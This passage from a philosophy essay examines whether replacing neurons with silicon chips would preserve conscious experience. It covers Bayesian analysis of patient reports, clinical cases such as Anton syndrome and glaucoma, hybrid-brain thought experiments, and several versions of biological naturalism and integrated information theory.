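I think the defender's reply makes the sceptic's position harder to accept. Mogensen, who wants to resist the fading argument, agrees that something bizarre is happening to Joe and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument's assumptions about introspection. But even a repaired argument would rest on a general principle about conscious beings, and a patient's report of "no change" would not strengthen it.

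### Putting numbers on a report

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate how much a report should change someone's mind. Let K be the hypothesis that a kind of chip keeps the patient's experience, and L the hypothesis that it loses it. If N is a report of no change, then

P(K | N) = P(K) × P(N | K) / [P(K) × P(N | K) + P(L) × P(N | L)]

where P(N | K) is the probability of hearing "no change" if the chip keeps the experience, and P(N | L) is the probability of hearing it if the chip doesn't. Suppose someone is undecided, so that P(K) and P(L) are both 0.5.

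If the copy is perfect, the patient is certain to report no change whichever hypothesis is true. After hearing the report, someone who started at 0.5 is therefore still at 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, and a sceptic who started at 0.1 is still at 0.1.

With an imperfect copy, suppose the probability that the patient reports "no change" is 0.9 if the chip keeps the experience and 0.6 if it doesn't. A report of "no change" then raises the probability that the chip keeps the experience from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. A complaint lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 0.2. The test seems to work, and a complaint is more informative than a report of "no change".

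But the figure of 0.6 assumes that a patient who loses an experience has a fair chance of saying so because of the loss. The loss can affect what the patient says only if the chip also sends different signals. If faulty signals are equally common whether or not silicon supports experience, both figures should be 0.9, and the report is again no evidence either way.

A chip might alter both function and experience. Suppose experience depends on nitric oxide, which also affects neighbouring cells. Replacing a neuron with a chip that didn't release it would remove the experience and disturb the neighbouring cells, and the patient might complain. But because the chip would have changed function as well as experience, Chalmers would expect a complaint too. If engineers added a supply of nitric oxide for the neighbouring cells, the complaint might stop without anyone knowing whether the experience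 had returned.

Testing more patients helps less than it would if their reports were independent. Ten independent reports of no change would raise the probability that the experience remains from 0.5 to about 0.98. But if one patient's introspection can't detect the loss, the next patient's probably can't either. Suppose that, if the chip loses the experience, there is an even chance that no patient could ever notice. If none could, each would report no change with a probability of 0.9, the same as if the experience remained. If patients would often notice, that probability is 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the first report has the same effect as before. Ten reports, however, raise the probability that the experience remains only to about 0.67, and further reports can't raise it above two-thirds, because they can't rule out a loss that no patient would notice.

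| Assumption | After one report of no change | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faulty signals are equally common either way | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patients may notice a loss, each independently | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| There is an even chance that nobody could notice a loss | 0.6 | 0.67 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend partly on which theory of consciousness is true. On global workspace theories, conscious information is available to many parts of the brain, usually including those that produce reports. On local recurrence theories, experience can arise from activity within the visual areas, so people may have some experiences they can't report. As Schwitzgebel points out, relying on introspection risks assuming that such theories are false.

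### People who don't notice that they can't see

People with Anton syndrome have gone blind, usually from damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, but insist that they can see. They may describe a doctor's clothes incorrectly, walk into furniture, and blame the lighting. These patients seem to show that someone can lose all visual experience without noticing.

Chalmers sets these patients aside because people with impaired reasoning can believe almost anything, including that they are Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation and doesn't make up stories to explain away his difficulties.

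Some patients who deny their blindness are confused or have poor memories, which supports Chalmers. But neurologists have also found patients who deny one disability and admit another. This suggests that the fault can lie in how the brain monitors a particular ability, rather than in reasoning generally. Schwitzgebel reports that Block thinks Joe has a pathology of this kind, which makes his introspection unreliable. Mogensen therefore asks Chalmers to explain why Joe's mistake should be so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which is a real condition.

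People with Anton syndrome may not be wrong about their experience, though. Some may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. They would then be right that they have visual experiences and wrong about where these come from. The Roman philosopher Seneca described a woman in his household who had gone blind without realising it, and kept asking to move because the house was dark. She was apparently right that she couldn't see anything, though she mistook the cause.

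Smaller losses more directly challenge Schneider's assumption that patients would notice a missing part of the visual field. A stroke can remove half of the field in both eyes, and many patients don't notice at first. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, often destroys vision at the edges so slowly that people with good reasoning don't notice until an optician tests them. Everyone also has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and hardly anyone notices it without a demonstration. People generally don't see a black patch where information is missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel warn that gradual change can make mistakes easier, and glaucoma seems to be an example.

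These people differ from Joe because their function has changed. A doctor can show them the loss by moving a light into the missing area and asking them to press a button when they see it. Joe would press the button every time. The clinical cases show that rational people can fail to notice a loss, but not that a loss can escape every test of behaviour.

Glaucoma suggests that a patient could be quite likely to report "no change" after a real loss of visual experience. Patients with glaucoma fail to notice their loss of vision even though signals are missing. A patient with a good chip would still have all the signals that normally accompany sight, and so would have less reason to suspect a loss.

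### Half a living brain and half an artificial one

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed connecting a living hemisphere of the brain to an artificial one. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, and the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, connects the two. Surgeons sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, a patient whose left hemisphere controls speech, as it usually does, can't name an object that appears only on the left side of the visual field, but may be able to pick it out with the left hand.

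In Watanabe's test, an artificial hemisphere would replace one of the subject's brain hemispheres. The subject would then report whether they saw both halves of the visual field as a single scene. If so, the artificial hemisphere would presumably be supplying half of the experience.

The design deals with part of the audience problem, because the hemisphere that gives the report is entirely biological. People who have lost a whole hemisphere to surgery are still conscious, so even someone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness should accept that there is a conscious subject who can introspect, and can't dismiss that subject as only slightly different from Robot.

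An artificial hemisphere would need an enormous connection to the biological one. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) reports that the largest electrode array at the time could record from 65,536 channels. That is about one channel for every 3,000 fibres in the corpus callosum, and the device would have to send signals as well as record them. The artificial hemisphere would also have to do the work of several billion cortical neurons.

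Even with a perfect connection, relying on the subject's report assumes that the living hemisphere can tell whether the artificial one has experience. In an ordinary person, the speaking hemisphere describes the left half of the scene using signals that cross the corpus callosum. If the artificial hemisphere sends the same signals, the subject will give the same description, whether or not the artificial hemisphere feels anything.

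A supporter could answer that these signals contain too little detail for the living hemisphere to produce half a visual field, so a rich experience of that half must arise in the artificial one. But the subject might only *judge* that the left half is rich in detail, much as healthy people tend to overestimate how much they see at the edges of their vision. The test also replaces a whole hemisphere at once, so it has no series of intermediate cases like Chalmers's.

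### Switching a small circuit

A more modest design would switch a small area of cortex between living tissue and a chip while the subject looked at something. This would be Chalmers's dancing qualia thought experiment with real equipment. The subject could compare the two conditions within seconds, which is more practical than asking patients about their sight before and after an operation. The experimenters could also randomize the order and keep it secret from the subject and from whoever recorded the answers.

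Suppose the subject has to guess 100 times whether the chip is on. Guessing at random would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time, so a score that high would suggest the subject could detect the switch. As a control, experimenters would also need to switch between two living circuits, or from the living circuit back to itself, because switching itself might disturb the brain.

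While disconnected, the chip would have to receive the same inputs as the tissue and keep up with its changes. The experimenters would also need a way to silence the tissue without damaging it, and even a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Schwitzgebel notes that a brain with a switch and two parallel circuits is not organised quite like an ordinary brain, which might matter if experience depends on the whole system.

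If the subject could detect the chip, its signals must differ from those of the tissue it replaced, but this wouldn't show that silicon lacked experience, because a faulty living graft might be just as noticeable. If the subject couldn't detect it, the chip's effects on the rest of the brain would be close enough to the original tissue's to escape notice. Concluding that the experience had also stayed the same requires assuming either that people can notice a change in experience even when every signal to the rest of the brain is unchanged, or that no such change can happen.

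The design would still be useful for checking local function, which is much harder to measure in a slice of tissue. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a similar use for the chip test. Some theorists think consciousness depends on a level of organisation between single cells and outward behaviour. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. Its supporters might use gradual replacement to check whether a new brain had kept the right internal structure, which is hard to tell from the outside.

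### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum adapt an older story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff into a thought experiment that separates the activity of neurons from its usual causes. They start from the hypothesis that neurons firing causes consciousness. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in her brain. The experimenters then make three changes.

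1. They play the recording back into the same neurons. An amplifier forces each cell's voltage to follow the recording and overrides all its other inputs. The cells that control her hand fire as before, so she presses the button.
2. They block all the synapses in her brain with light. This makes no difference to the firing, because the machine already controls every cell.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and continue the replay in both pieces. They could go on cutting until her neurons were scattered around the world.

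At each step, Gidon and colleagues ask whether the subject still experiences green. Someone who says no at the first step must accept that identical firing can occur with and without the experience. Someone who says yes at first but no at the second step must explain why the synapses matter when they no longer affect which cells fire. Someone who says yes throughout must accept that a scattered brain can be conscious.

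Gidon and colleagues contrast the replay with Pylyshyn's story, which keeps the causal relations between neurons and removes the biology. The replay, at least in its first two steps, keeps the biology and removes those causal relations. The neurons fire at the same times as before, but the machine causes each of them to fire, instead of one neuron causing another to fire.

Chalmers's principle doesn't require him to say that the participant still sees green. During the replay, each neuron's next state depends only on the recording, not on other neurons or outside input. If the light turned red, a working brain would respond, but the replayed one would carry on as if the light were green. The participant is therefore no longer a functional isomorph of her earlier self. A functionalist can say no at the first step by arguing that experience depends on how neurons affect each other, not just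 on when they fire.

Parts of the technique already exist. Researchers have replayed a recorded spike into one side of a squid's giant synapse, and the cell on the other side responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike. A whole human brain would need about 1.3 million times as many channels as the largest array Gidon and colleagues mention, and each channel would have to control its neuron as well as record it. If experience also depended on calcium, neurotransmitters or glia, the machine would have to record and replay those too.

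Better equipment wouldn't make the participant's report more useful. Her button press during the replay is part of the recording, so it isn't evidence of what she is experiencing now. The thought experiment doesn't rely on her introspection, but only because readers have to decide for themselves whether she is conscious.

A smaller version would replay activity only in the colour areas. The rest of the brain would work normally, so the participant could answer questions and say something new. But as long as those areas sent their neighbours the same signals as before, she would still report green, whether or not experience depends on the causal connections that the replay overrode.

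## What hybrids imply for views that tie consciousness to biology

A patient's report can't show whether a chip supports experience, so the answer depends largely on which theory of experience is right. Biological naturalists disagree about which biological properties experience needs, and a hybrid that counts against one version of their view may be compatible with another.

### Four claims

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are. According to de Weerd, who reviewed the debate for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, some other writers use the term to mean that particular biological properties are necessary for consciousness, whether or not the whole system is alive, while others mainly mean that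 functionalism is false.

At least four separate claims matter for gradual replacement.

- The cell claim: every working part of the conscious process must be a living cell.
- The organism claim: whatever is conscious must be a living thing that maintains itself.
- The electrochemical claim: the process must use the kind of electrical and chemical signals that neurons use.
- The dynamics claim: the process must have the brain's large-scale patterns of activity, such as rhythms that spread across many cells.

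Searle rejected the cell claim, and Seth doesn't make it, but people rely on something like it when they assume that every chip must take away a little experience. Sodium ions, dopamine molecules and the fluid between cells aren't alive, yet a brain can't work without them, so a defender of the claim would have to treat the cell as the smallest part that counts.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists in another way. Some think ordinary computers could never match the broad abilities of a simple conscious animal, such as a frog. Others think a computerised frog might do everything a frog does and still feel nothing, because experience depends on finer processes. He places the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in the first group, Searle in the second, and Block partly in both. The first group should expect gradual replacement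 to fail as engineering, because at some stage the patient would function differently. Only the second group has to disagree with Chalmers about what would happen if the engineering succeeded.

### The argument from metabolism

Seth gives a detailed case for tying experience to life. It starts with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, a person's experience is the brain's current best guess about what is causing the signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but mainly to regulate the body rather than to learn its state. When someone stands up, for example, the brain has to raise their blood pressure to keep them from fainting. Seth thinks emotions come from these predictions, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad.

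Keeping the body alive also involves each cell keeping itself alive, and in neurons this affects the signals they send. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels on spikes that help protect a neuron from reactive oxygen species, damaging chemicals that can build up inside it. These spikes also carry signals to other cells.

A chip has no such chemicals to get rid of, but if its neighbours respond to these spikes, an exact copy has to send them anyway. Its designers could simulate the build-up and trigger a spike whenever the simulated level got too high. The neighbours would then receive the right signals, which would satisfy a functionalist. The example supports Cao's point that few materials could do a neuron's job, but it doesn't show that metabolism matters to experience once the signals are right.

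Seth turns to autopoiesis, the process by which a system continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. A cell makes the membrane and molecular machinery that keep it going, whereas a car factory makes cars but not the factory itself. Seth therefore thinks that what a cell is can't be separated from what it does.

He connects this to perception through the free energy principle, which describes how living systems stay within the narrow range of states in which they can survive. One way to write free energy is

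F = −ln p(s) + D

where p(s) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to its sensory state, s. The term −ln p(s) is called surprisal, and it is large when the state is unexpected. D measures how far the system's guess about the causes of s is from the best possible guess, and it can't be negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

Suppose the current state has a probability of 0.1, which gives a surprisal of about 2.3, and D is 0.5, so F is about 2.8. The system can lower F to 2.3 through perception, by improving its guess until D is zero. It can also act to reach a state with a probability of 0.5, which lowers F to about 0.7 if its guess stays perfect. For a human body, the expected states include a temperature near 37 degrees, so keeping F low in the long run helps it stay alive.

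Seth suggests that metabolism and perception both minimise free energy, and that this may in some physical sense be a single process. If so, a silicon neuron that only sent the right spikes would lack the lower levels of a process that normally runs from the cell's chemistry up to experience. He acknowledges that the equivalence is disputed and that his case may be wrong.

Seth also distinguishes a weak version of biological naturalism from a strong one. On the weak version, experience depends on functional properties, such as electromagnetic fields or very precise timing, that perhaps only living systems can have. On the strong version, which he favours, experience depends on living material itself. Neither version requires carbon, so he leaves room for an artificial system that is conscious because it is alive.

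### Objections to the argument

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but doubts the argument from prediction that Seth uses to reach it. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for decades with few surprises, but he will never mate unless he leaves. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether the timing was right. Neither animal acts this way to make its sensations more predictable. If Godfrey-Smith is right, prediction is a poor link between metabolism and experience, though metabolism might matter for some other reason.

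Other critics ask why free energy or autopoiesis should matter for consciousness in particular. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical review, quotes several of the published replies. Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people under anaesthesia still breathe and digest food. Fleming and Shea want a test of whether the properties Seth ties to consciousness occur only when consciousness does.

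These examples would refute the view that metabolism is enough for consciousness, but Seth claims only that life is necessary. A candle needs oxygen to burn, yet most rooms full of oxygen contain no fire. Putting a jar over the candle shows that it needs oxygen. The equivalent test for metabolism would be to remove it from part of a brain while keeping all the signals the same, as gradual replacement would do. But the patient's report couldn't reveal the result, because the same signals would produce the same report.

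A neuron's function depends closely on its material, but that isn't enough to establish the point either, because a silicon circuit's function can too. Seth describes circuits that Adrian Thompson designed with a program that imitates evolution. Some worked only when their components were in particular places, and others depended on the temperature of the room. An engineer who copied one of these circuits onto another chip might find that it no longer worked, but that wouldn't mean the first chip was alive.

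### Chemistry and large-scale activity

Block suggested in 2025 that electrochemical signalling might matter for consciousness. According to De Weerd, the reasons biological naturalists give for thinking such properties matter are very tentative. Still, there is a reasonable case for taking the idea seriously. In every brain that people agree is conscious, the organisation that functionalists care about occurs together with electrochemical signalling. Studying more animals can't separate the two, so the evidence for functionalism is also evidence for Block's suggestion.

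An artificial neuron could satisfy the electrochemical claim without being alive. Levi and Fujii's fluid-filled device, which uses real potassium ions, comes closer than the solid-state neuron, although it is a much worse copy of a cell. The claim also implies that the chips inside a replaced region contribute nothing to experience, however well the region's edges work, because those chips exchange only digital signals with each other.

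Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, emphasises the brain's large-scale activity. When many neurons are active together, their currents add up to electric fields that extend through the tissue and can slightly affect when other neurons fire. A chip might send the right spikes and still produce the wrong field. Seth reports that Godfrey-Smith argues, partly because of these fields and partly because of metabolism and fine-grained timing, that silicon parts would inevitably change how the brain works internally and how the person behaves.

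If a field affects when other neurons fire, it is part of the local function, and Chalmers's surgeon has to copy it. If it doesn't affect what neurons do, Godfrey-Smith would need a separate argument that it matters to experience. His view is therefore less opposed to Chalmers's principle than it appears. Both could accept that a good enough copy would be conscious and still disagree about whether anyone could make one out of silicon.

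### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to physical causes rather than to life. Its measure, Φ (phi), captures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Suppose two switches keep copying each other's previous position. Someone who knows both positions can predict their next positions, but someone who studies each switch alone can't predict anything. If signals run only one way through a system, its Φ is zero. According to the theory, among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

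In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical layout, not its material. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect a perfect digital simulation of a brain to feel nothing. Each transistor in a computer depends on only a few others, so they think the machine would break up into many small systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran.

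Shanahan argues that integrated information theory implies fading qualia. In his version of gradual replacement, tiny devices send each neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. Once two connected neurons are both simulated on the computer, so is the connection between them. The brain's physical feedback loops therefore disappear one by one, while the simulated loops keep working. Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, gradually falls to a negligible level. The theory doesn't necessarily predict fading in Chalmers's original version, because chips that replace the cells in place, with physical connections between them, might preserve many of the loops.

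The fading might not be smooth either. Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *AI and Consciousness* that, according to integrated information theory, a tiny change in a system's surroundings can greatly increase or reduce its consciousness. As more of the brain moves to the computer, some remaining piece of living tissue might suddenly have a higher Φ than the whole, and experience would then shrink to what that piece could support.

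Shanahan thinks the prediction of fading exposes a weakness in the theory. He imagines that someone replaces Tononi's neurons without telling him. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he sees a scan of his head, he has to reject the scan, admit that he feels nothing, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects him to give up the theory.

Twin Tononi's change of mind wouldn't show that he was conscious, just as Joe's report wouldn't show that Joe was. Shanahan's better argument concerns the living Tononi, who is certain that he is conscious but didn't learn this by measuring his Φ. The two men make the same claims because of matching chains of causes, and the amount of Φ plays no part in either chain, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be entitled to certainty. The same question arises for Seth's strong version if chips could match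 every signal that living neurons send.

Shanahan also proposes a bet. Surgeons would switch Tononi to the simulation, torture him, erase the memory and switch him back, and he would receive $10,000. If the theory is right, nobody would suffer, yet Shanahan doubts that even a poor and dedicated supporter would accept. A refusal might only show that the supporter wasn't completely sure. Someone who was 95 per cent confident could still think a 5 per cent chance of agony wasn't worth the money.

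### One neuron, half the cortex, all of it

The table compares what these views imply when surgeons replace parts of the cortex and leave the rest of the brain and body alive. It assumes the devices are digital and have the right effects on any living neighbours. Apart from Shanahan's argument about integrated information theory, the entries are inferences from these views' claims rather than predictions their supporters have published.

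| View | One cortical neuron | Half the cortex | All of the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | No change | No change | No change |
| Cell claim | No noticeable change | Only what the living half can support | Little or no experience |
| Organism claim | No change | No reason to expect a loss | No reason to expect a loss |
| Seth's strong version, applied to the tissue itself | No noticeable change | Reduced experience | Little or no experience |
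| Electrochemical claim | No noticeable change | Reduced experience | Little or no experience |
| Dynamics claim | No noticeable change | Depends on whether the rhythms and fields survive | Depends on whether the rhythms and fields survive |
| Integrated information theory, neurons simulated on an ordinary computer | Φ falls very slightly | Φ falls, perhaps suddenly | Φ is very low |

The first column gives nobody a reason to change their mind. A defender of the cell claim can more plausibly say that the chip is outside the conscious process and only supplies it with signals, as PRIMA does, than that one chip makes the process no longer fully living. On that stricter reading, a single chip should end all experience, which is hard to believe.

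The views differ in the second column, where the cell claim's prediction also depends on which half of the neurons the surgeon replaces. If all the chips are on the left side, the right hemisphere is still intact. People can be conscious with one hemisphere, so the cell claim predicts a reduced experience. If the surgeon instead replaces every second neuron throughout the cortex, the number of chips is the same, but no region is left in which living neurons mainly exchange signals with other living neurons. The cell claim might then predict no experience at all, while for a functionalist the arrangement makes no difference.

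This gives a defender of the cell claim an awkward choice. If living neurons can form a conscious process while most of their signals pass through chips, it is unclear why the chips aren't part of that process. If the neurons can't, experience might disappear early in a scattered replacement, while most of the brain is still alive.

### Whether working mixtures remove the line

The biologist Michael Levin thinks hybrids undermine the distinction between organisms and machines. His laboratory makes xenobots and anthrobots, small moving clusters of frog and human cells, respectively, that behave in ways the cells don't in the body. Anthrobots, for example, are made of human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin (2025) complains that many people who distinguish organisms from machines never define "machine", and that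 the distinction leaves them with "unsolvable pseudo-problems" about cyborgs, augmented humans and robots controlled by living neurons.

Rouleau and Levin (2024), in *Discussions of machine versus living intelligence need more clarity*, argue that the usual distinctions between machines and living things haven't kept up with developmental biology and hybrid robotics. Rouleau and Levin (2025), in *Brains and Where Else?*, add that many of the mechanisms found in brains are older than neurons, so minds may have existed before brains did. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth, similarly argues from hybrids of evolved and engineered material that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

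Anyone who thinks that each object is either an organism or a machine, and never both, has trouble classifying a person with a retinal chip. But a biological naturalist doesn't need such a strict division. A brain that works together with a chip may still depend on its living part for experience, just as the petrol engine in a hybrid car still needs petrol even though the car also runs on electricity.

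Levin's examples also support more than one conclusion. Seth cites the same xenobots and anthrobots as evidence that living material has abilities that silicon lacks, and he reports that Levin thinks biological material may allow some kinds of intelligence that other materials can't. Much of the research that Rouleau and Levin discuss concerns how well cells, tissues and hybrids solve problems, which an observer can measure. A biological naturalist can accept those results and still ask whether the cells, tissues or hybrids feel anything.

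Levin might reply that this is another pseudo-problem. But whether a patient with half a silicon cortex could still feel pain would matter to that patient, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone defines "machine". The argument from mixtures gives biological naturalists a good reason to name the property they care about instead of relying on the word "biological". Whether a particular hybrid has that property is a separate question.

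### How much silicon is too much

A biological naturalist could accept that the line is vague, or that it depends on the proportion of living tissue. Intermediate cases alone therefore can't refute the view, just as dusk doesn't refute the difference between day and night. Mogensen's defence of borderline consciousness relies on this kind of vagueness.

Proportion is harder to define, because it depends on what is being counted. Replacing the whole cerebellum would make the brain about four-fifths silicon by number of neurons, but the patient's experience would probably be much the same. If the whole cortex were replaced instead, the brain would be less than one-fifth silicon, yet on several of the views above the patient would have little experience left. A useful threshold would have to apply to the tissue that experience depends on, and nobody knows exactly which tissue that is.

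A minimum proportion of living tissue for consciousness would also need a justification. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* raises a problem for biological naturalists who are dualists, who think experience is distinct from matter and that natural laws link the two. One would expect fundamental laws to be simple, and a law that depended on messy biological details wouldn't be. A law that required at least 40 per cent living tissue would fit that expectation even less well. Someone who thinks experience *is* a biological process avoids this problem, because they don't need an extra law to connect the process to experience.

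Consciousness might have a sharp boundary even though life doesn't. Schwitzgebel lists having a sharp boundary among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and argues that nobody can tell by introspection or conceptual analysis which of them are. If the boundary is sharp, the biological naturalist again has to accept the sudden disappearance of consciousness that Chalmers finds so implausible.

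### A living person with a silicon brain

People with pacemakers, metal hips or retinal chips are still alive. Someone whose entire cortex was silicon would presumably be alive too, as long as their heart, lungs and other organs kept working. The organism claim therefore gives no reason to expect that person to lose experience, although many people drawn to the claim would probably expect it.

One could object that the body doesn't make or repair the chips, so they aren't part of the self-maintaining system. But organisms already contain parts they can't renew. Adults can't regrow tooth enamel, for example, and we don't consider them less alive for it. A silicon cortex might even help keep the organism alive, without being alive itself, by making the person eat when hungry and pull their hand away from a flame.

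Seth could answer that the tissue responsible for experience has to be alive, and the strong version of his view seems to suggest this. But that is a further claim, because a person can be a living system even if the relevant neurons in their brain have no metabolism. An argument that consciousness evolved to keep organisms alive connects it to the whole organism, but doesn't show that every organ involved in consciousness has to be made of living cells. The heart's role in keeping people alive likewise doesn't mean that an artificial heart can't do the job.

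Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, hold an especially strong form of the organism claim. They think conscious experience is a fundamental part of reality, and that a self-maintaining living body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. They use "experience" to mean either how things feel or undergoing the process of life, which continues even in dreamless sleep. A person with a silicon cortex would still have experience in the second sense because their body would still be alive. But Chalmers's question is about how things feel, and someone can be alive in dreamless sleep without feeling anything.

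The organism claim may also exclude fewer machines than its supporters want. Schwitzgebel describes a solar-powered robot that looks for energy, finds and replaces its own faulty parts, repairs its shell and perhaps builds copies of itself. He thinks it would meet a minimal standard for autopoiesis, even though it wouldn't make its parts molecule by molecule, as a cell does.

Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, presents this as a dilemma. Most of the properties Seth mentions currently belong only to living things, but engineers may soon build systems that have them. If biological naturalists stick to those properties, they may have to call such systems alive. If they instead keep switching to properties that machines still lack, their view will change each time engineers succeed.

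Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism as the view that no mathematical description of a system's organisation captures what makes it conscious, whether the description uses the mathematics of computers or something richer. On a functionalist view, by contrast, all beings that can feel pain share some organisation that could be described mathematically, for example with Chalmers's list of components, states and rules.

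Kleiner's definition avoids having to define life, and it explains why a perfect copy might fail, since the surgeon's chips come from a description of each neuron. But it doesn't identify anything the chips lack, so if a patient lost some experience after a replacement, it wouldn't help anyone work out why.

### Which hybrids bear on which claims

Existing hybrids test these views unevenly, partly because most of them leave the important tissue alive.

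| Hybrid | What it bears on | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMA, the retinal chip | Silicon can do some of the work of neurons in a living, conscious person, as the organism claim allows | The other claims, if experience doesn't arise in photoreceptors |
| Electronic oscillators joined to a living neuron | Living and artificial parts can sustain a rhythm together, which is relevant to the dynamics claim | Whether any such rhythm matters to experience |
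| BrainBow | An artificial population can partly restore synchrony | The cell and organism claims, since the cells were in a dish |
| Devices that sense and release neurotransmitter | Chemical signalling doesn't require a living cell | Whether chemical signalling is necessary for experience |
| The hippocampal device | Artificial signals can affect what a person remembers | All four claims, since living cells still produce the hippocampus's output |
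| Cultured neurons that control a robot | Living, electrochemical tissue can exist without being part of an organism | Whether the culture has any experience |
| Hébert's grafts of young tissue | A brain might survive the gradual replacement of its cells | All four claims, because the new tissue is alive |

The cultured neurons are alive and use ordinary electrical and chemical signals, but they don't belong to an organism that feeds and repairs itself, and someone in the laboratory has to keep them alive. The PRIMA retinal chip, by contrast, is a non-living part of a complete organism. Cerebral organoids, which Seth mentions, are similar to the cultures. They are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and they usually have no body. If consciousness requires an organism, organoids can't have it, but if it only requires the right living tissue, a large, well-organised organoid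 might.

Replacing the colour areas of the cortex would distinguish more of the views. Silicon chips there would challenge the claims that consciousness requires living cells or electrochemical signalling, but not the claim that it requires a living organism, since the patient would still be one. Artificial neurons that used real ions and neurotransmitters would meet the electrochemical requirement without being alive. If the two devices affected the surrounding tissue differently, researchers could learn which properties the brain needs to work. If their effects were identical, the electrochemical claim would imply that only the patient with the artificial chemical neurons could see colour as before, while a functionalist would expect both patients to see it equally well.
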